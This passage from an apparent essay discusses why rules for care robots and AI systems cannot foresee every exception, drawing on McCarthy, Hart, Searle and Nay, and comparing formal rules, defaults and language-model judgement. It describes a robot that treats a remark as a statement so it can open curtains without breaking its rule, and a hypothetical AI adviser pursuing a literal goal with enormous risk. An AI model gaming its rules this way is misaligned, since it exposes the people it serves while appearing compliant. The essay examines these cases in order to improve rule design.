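It would also need a rule that connects wishes with actions. In Perrault and Allen's rule, if someone wants an effect, it is plausible that they want an action that produces it. By this rule, it is plausible that Ann wants someone to set fire to the curtains, because that would make the room warmer. The program gives a plan a lower rating if it has effects the speaker doesn't want, but it must first know that Ann doesn't want a fire. Perrault and Allen stress that none of their rules guarantees a true conclusion. They also describe a recruiter who asks each candidate in a room "Can you write a sort/merge program?" The recruiter wants an answer, and a listener who started programming would have misunderstood.

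An ethical rule may apply only if a remark counts as a request. Suppose an undressed, calm user says "It is dark in here." If the robot treats this as a request to open the curtains, the curtain rule requires it to refuse and explain why. If it treats the remark as a statement of fact, it can decide to help by opening the curtains, which exposes the user without breaking the rule, because the rule doesn't cover opening them unasked. A ban on opening the curtains whenever the user is undressed and calm, whether or not the user asked, could prevent this.

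### Why nobody can list every exception

Searle thinks people can't write down everything they mean, and *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses his reasons. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes that the restaurant won't encase the steak in concrete or deliver it to the customer's house. Every sentence depends on an indefinite number of such assumptions. Writing one down doesn't remove the difficulty, because the new words depend on further assumptions. For example, "Bring the steak on a plate" doesn't specify that the plate should be clean.

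Searle also claimed that people can say whatever they can mean. Recanati argues that the natural reading of this claim conflicts with what Searle later found about background assumptions. A weaker reading, that people can always say directly what they would otherwise only hint at, avoids the conflict. Controlled languages can help people do this. Ann can replace her remark with "Robbie, close the window!", but she still relies on the robot to close it gently and to check that nobody's hand is in the way.

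In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist McCarthy calls a related difficulty the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of more conditions. A rule that listed them all would be almost impossible to apply, because the program would have to check every one first.

McCarthy also imagines giving someone the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who have to cross a river in a small boat. The person suggests a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't rule out, and then a helicopter. When told the proper solution, the person objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. Each objection is logically sound, and if another sentence is added to the puzzle to rule one out, the person can raise another.

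The same problem affects a care robot's rule, "If the robot opens the curtains then the room becomes light." This is false at night, when the motor jams, or when a lorry has parked against the window. These exceptions could be added to the rule, but it would still miss others, such as a decorator's dust sheet covering the window.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another kind of gap, which he called the open texture of rules. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Whoever applies the rule has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment.

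Suppose a care home's rule is that the robot must not film in bedrooms. A resident asks it to hold a video call with her granddaughter while her roommate sleeps in the next bed. The robot would send live video but store nothing. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of surveillance and never considered whether a sleeping roommate's privacy outweighs a family call. Applying the rule here requires a decision about which matters more, whereas applying a vague word such as "warm" requires a threshold.

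Everyone agrees that a jammed motor stops the curtains from opening, so a robot with enough knowledge could handle McCarthy's cases without asking anybody. More knowledge wouldn't settle the video call case, because reasonable people who knew all the facts could still disagree about it.

Formal rules can hide such a choice. If the robot's signature contains an event called "Filming", a programmer has to decide whether a video call triggers it, and the solver will then report a definite answer. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations for the same driving data. A speed limit doesn't specify, for example, whether a driver who speeds, slows down briefly and speeds up again has committed one offence or two.

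### Asking the user

The simplest response to an unstated condition is to ask about it. A file program could report "Both names refer to the same folder. This will delete all 412 files and leave no copies", then wait for an answer. This is much more useful than "Are you sure?", which gives the user no new information and which most people learn to click through. If Ann is asked "Shall I close the window?", she only has to answer yes or no, rather than list everything she might want. She also doesn't have to give an order, which matters because people often make requests indirectly to be polite.

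A robot can ask only when it detects that something is in doubt. The script had no test for identical folders, so it couldn't ask about them. A robot that asked about every background assumption would be too annoying to use, and some people can't answer, such as someone lying unconscious on the floor. With ethical rules, the person who can answer also may not be the person whose interests are at stake. For example, the resident who wants the video call can't consent for her sleeping roommate.

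### Adding default assumptions

McCarthy's own solution is to state the general rule with a single broad exception: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. For the curtains, the rule would be

∀t (¬∃z Prevents(z, t) → LightAfter(t))

If nothing prevents the robot from opening the curtains at time *t*, the room is light afterwards. A classical reasoner can't use this rule until someone proves that there are no obstacles. Circumscription lets the reasoner apply the rule by assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. It considers only models in which as few things as possible count as obstacles, and accepts whatever is true in all of them. Like default negation, it withdraws a conclusion when someone adds a relevant fact.

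If the facts mention no obstacle, the reasoner concludes that the room will be light. If it knows only that the motor or the rail is stopping the curtains, it concludes that just one of them is, because one obstacle is enough to satisfy the facts. If a technician then finds that the motor is at fault, the reasoner assumes that the rail is fine. That is a sensible guess, but someone should test the rail. McCarthy likewise says that people may rely on such an assumption when solving the puzzle but should treat it as a hypothesis at a real river.

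Default assumptions can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. Answer set solvers normally assume that different names refer to different things. If one folder has two names, a solver with this default will conclude that there are two folders and that, if one is deleted, the other will still hold a copy of every file.

A rule's author can choose a more cautious default, such as "never delete the last copy of a file". This rule is short, anyone can inspect it, and it covers all three failures of the file script, including any the user would never have thought of. But someone who finds a scan of their passport in a shared folder may want every copy deleted, so this default needs an exception too. An author who understands the purpose of a request can greatly reduce the number of exceptions, but can't get rid of them.

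Defaults don't resolve cases like the video call. An author could allow anything the rule doesn't clearly forbid, or forbid anything it doesn't clearly allow. Either policy would produce an answer, but nobody would have weighed the roommate's privacy against the call.

### Leaving interpretation to a language model

A language model has absorbed many of the assumptions that people leave unstated, and its developers can describe in plain English how it should use them. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. The constitution relies mostly on judgement and has only a short list of absolute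 prohibitions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Nay argues for this kind of guidance by comparing instructions with contracts, whose authors can't foresee every contingency either. In his hypothetical example, a client tells an AI financial adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. The developers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next client retires with investments that are worth a lot on paper but would lose their value if anyone tried to sell them. Nay would instead use legal standards, such as a financial adviser's duty to act loyally in the client's interests. Courts have applied that duty to many situations its authors never imagined, so a model can learn what the duty requires from their decisions.

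To see whether models understood the duty, Nay tested them on thousands of questions drawn from US court opinions. A model from 2020 answered 27% correctly, which was worse than chance, and OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 answered 78%. Current models would very probably score higher. But recognising what a duty requires in a court case is easier than acting on it during a task. In early 2023, ChatGPT could presumably have explained why it is dangerous to compare a folder with itself, but the script it wrote didn't check for this. A current model would be more likely to include the check.

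Even a very high score wouldn't show how a model will apply a principle to the next case. For the formal curtain rule, a program can check every combination of conditions and prove that the robot never has to open the curtains for a calm, undressed user. Nobody can run the same check on "respect the user's privacy", because the principle has no fixed list of cases and its application depends on the model. The words themselves are also open-textured. Two models with the same instructions may give different answers about the video call, and so may one model on two occasions.

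The formal rule can be given a proof because it ignores everything outside its signature. A robot that follows it will keep the curtains closed for a calm, undressed user even if the window faces a blank wall and nobody could see in. A model guided by the principle of privacy would probably detect the wall and open the curtains. But it might also be wrong about the wall, or a persuasive visitor could convince it that nobody is outside.

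For the file request, a developer could use both methods. A language model would interpret the request and write the script, and a fixed program would refuse to run it unless the contents of every deleted file still existed elsewhere. The model might notice that the folders are the same and ask the user. If it didn't, the check would still protect the last copies. The check works because somebody foresaw the loss and could define it exactly. Nobody has done that for the video call, so the robot would do better to suggest making the call in the lounge, or to wait until the roommate wakes up and ask her.
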